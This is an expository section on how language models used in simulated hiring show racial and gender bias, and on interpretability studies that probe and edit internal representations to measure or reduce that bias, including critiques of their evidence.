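### Simulated hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran the same kinds of test on large language models that choose job candidates. They gave the models real IT résumés with names that suggested different races and genders, and told them not to discriminate. The models showed little bias when the prompt was simple. When it also included details such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12%. This happened in both open models and commercial ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet.

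A model that behaves without bias in a simple test may therefore still encode race and use it elsewhere. To show this from the inside, Karvonen and Marks computed the difference between the average vectors for two groups at each layer, using separate synthetic prompts. They divided each coordinate by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1, which gave a direction $u$. While the model read a résumé, they moved every vector to the midpoint $b$ between the groups along that direction:

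$$v' = v - (u \cdot v - b)\,u$$

In the open models, where this change was possible, the gaps fell below 2.5% in every setting and usually below 1%. The change also worked when the name did not indicate race but the résumé mentioned membership in a historically Black college's alumni network. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by under 0.5% for two models and by 1% to 3.7% for the Gemma-3 models.

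This edit doesn't make the representations linearly guarded. Dividing by the standard deviations generally turns $u$ away from the line joining the two group means, so the means still differ after the edit and a linear probe could find the difference. Karvonen and Marks needed to change only the part of the representation that affected the decision, which is much easier than erasing race.

Whether such a direction works in other settings is less certain. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) used simulated university admissions to locate a representation of race in a Gemma model, then edited the same part of the vectors during simulated hiring. The bias score fell by 63%, from 7.28 to 2.67. The same approach did not meaningfully reduce bias in LLaMA 3.2, and the paper concludes that how a model represents race depends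 on the decision it is making. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026), which combines probes with changes to individual neurons, offers another possible reason. It found information about race and ethnicity spread across many neurons, with more emphasis on geography in some models and on language or culture in others.

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for bias indirectly, by measuring how strongly a model represents a person as an expert. They averaged the model's vectors for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences by beginners. In two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3-8B, adding or subtracting the resulting vector changed how often the model recommended hiring someone. In the smaller Gemma model, adding it raised the hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the rate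 to 24.8%.

Stating a user's race, gender or income also shifted the expertise score, even though the question stayed the same. The smaller Gemma model, for example, gave higher scores to users described as White or Black than to those described as Hispanic or Asian. Yet hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of behaviour underestimate the bias in a model's representations.

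That conclusion calls for caution because adding a large vector shows that expertise can affect hiring, but not that the much smaller shifts in expertise caused by demographics do. In the larger Gemma model, the hiring rate stayed at 78.4% when the vector was added and changed only when it was subtracted. In Llama, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones. The evidence for race and gender is also less clear than the main text suggests, since the caption to the chart of expertise scores and reading levels reports no significant differences for either.

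The absence of a hiring gap is uncertain too. The experiment used 111 résumés, so a gap of 2 or 3 percentage points would amount to two or three résumés, and the experiment might well have missed it. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications each and found gaps of about that size. One model favoured white-sounding names, while significant gaps in favour of Black-sounding names ranged from 0.4 to 3.0 points. The direction reversed between older and newer models, which the paper links to changes in training after pretraining.

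Even when a model both encodes and uses an attribute, how it uses the attribute may have little to do with how well it encodes it. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, studied Mistral-7B as a simulator of survey respondents. He compared how the model's vectors arrange six types of demographic group with how those groups answered a large American survey, and then intervened on the vectors. Intervening on a type of attribute whose arrangement matched the survey poorly had the clearest effect on the model's answers. The type that matched best had no effect that survived correction for multiple tests. Swapping a respondent's entire identity in the prompt moved the predictions by less than 2% of their error. A probe on one part of the model came 21% to 31% closer to the real survey answers than the model's own answers did, so the model contained information it wasn't using.

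Comparisons between probes and decisions also depend on the text that the researcher probes. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) describes a gender probe with an AUC of 1.0 on short templates such as "She is a doctor" and 0.70 on realistic text from the same model. About seven in ten of the realistic sentences mention no demographic attribute. If those sentences reveal nothing, even a perfect probe can't get above

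$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.7)^2 = 0.755$$

because it has to guess whenever both sentences in a comparison are uninformative. On a sample of 100 sentences with fewer markers, the AUC was 0.55. A researcher who compared that score with a model's hiring decisions on full résumés, where names and pronouns are everywhere, could wrongly conclude that the decisions were more biased than the representations.
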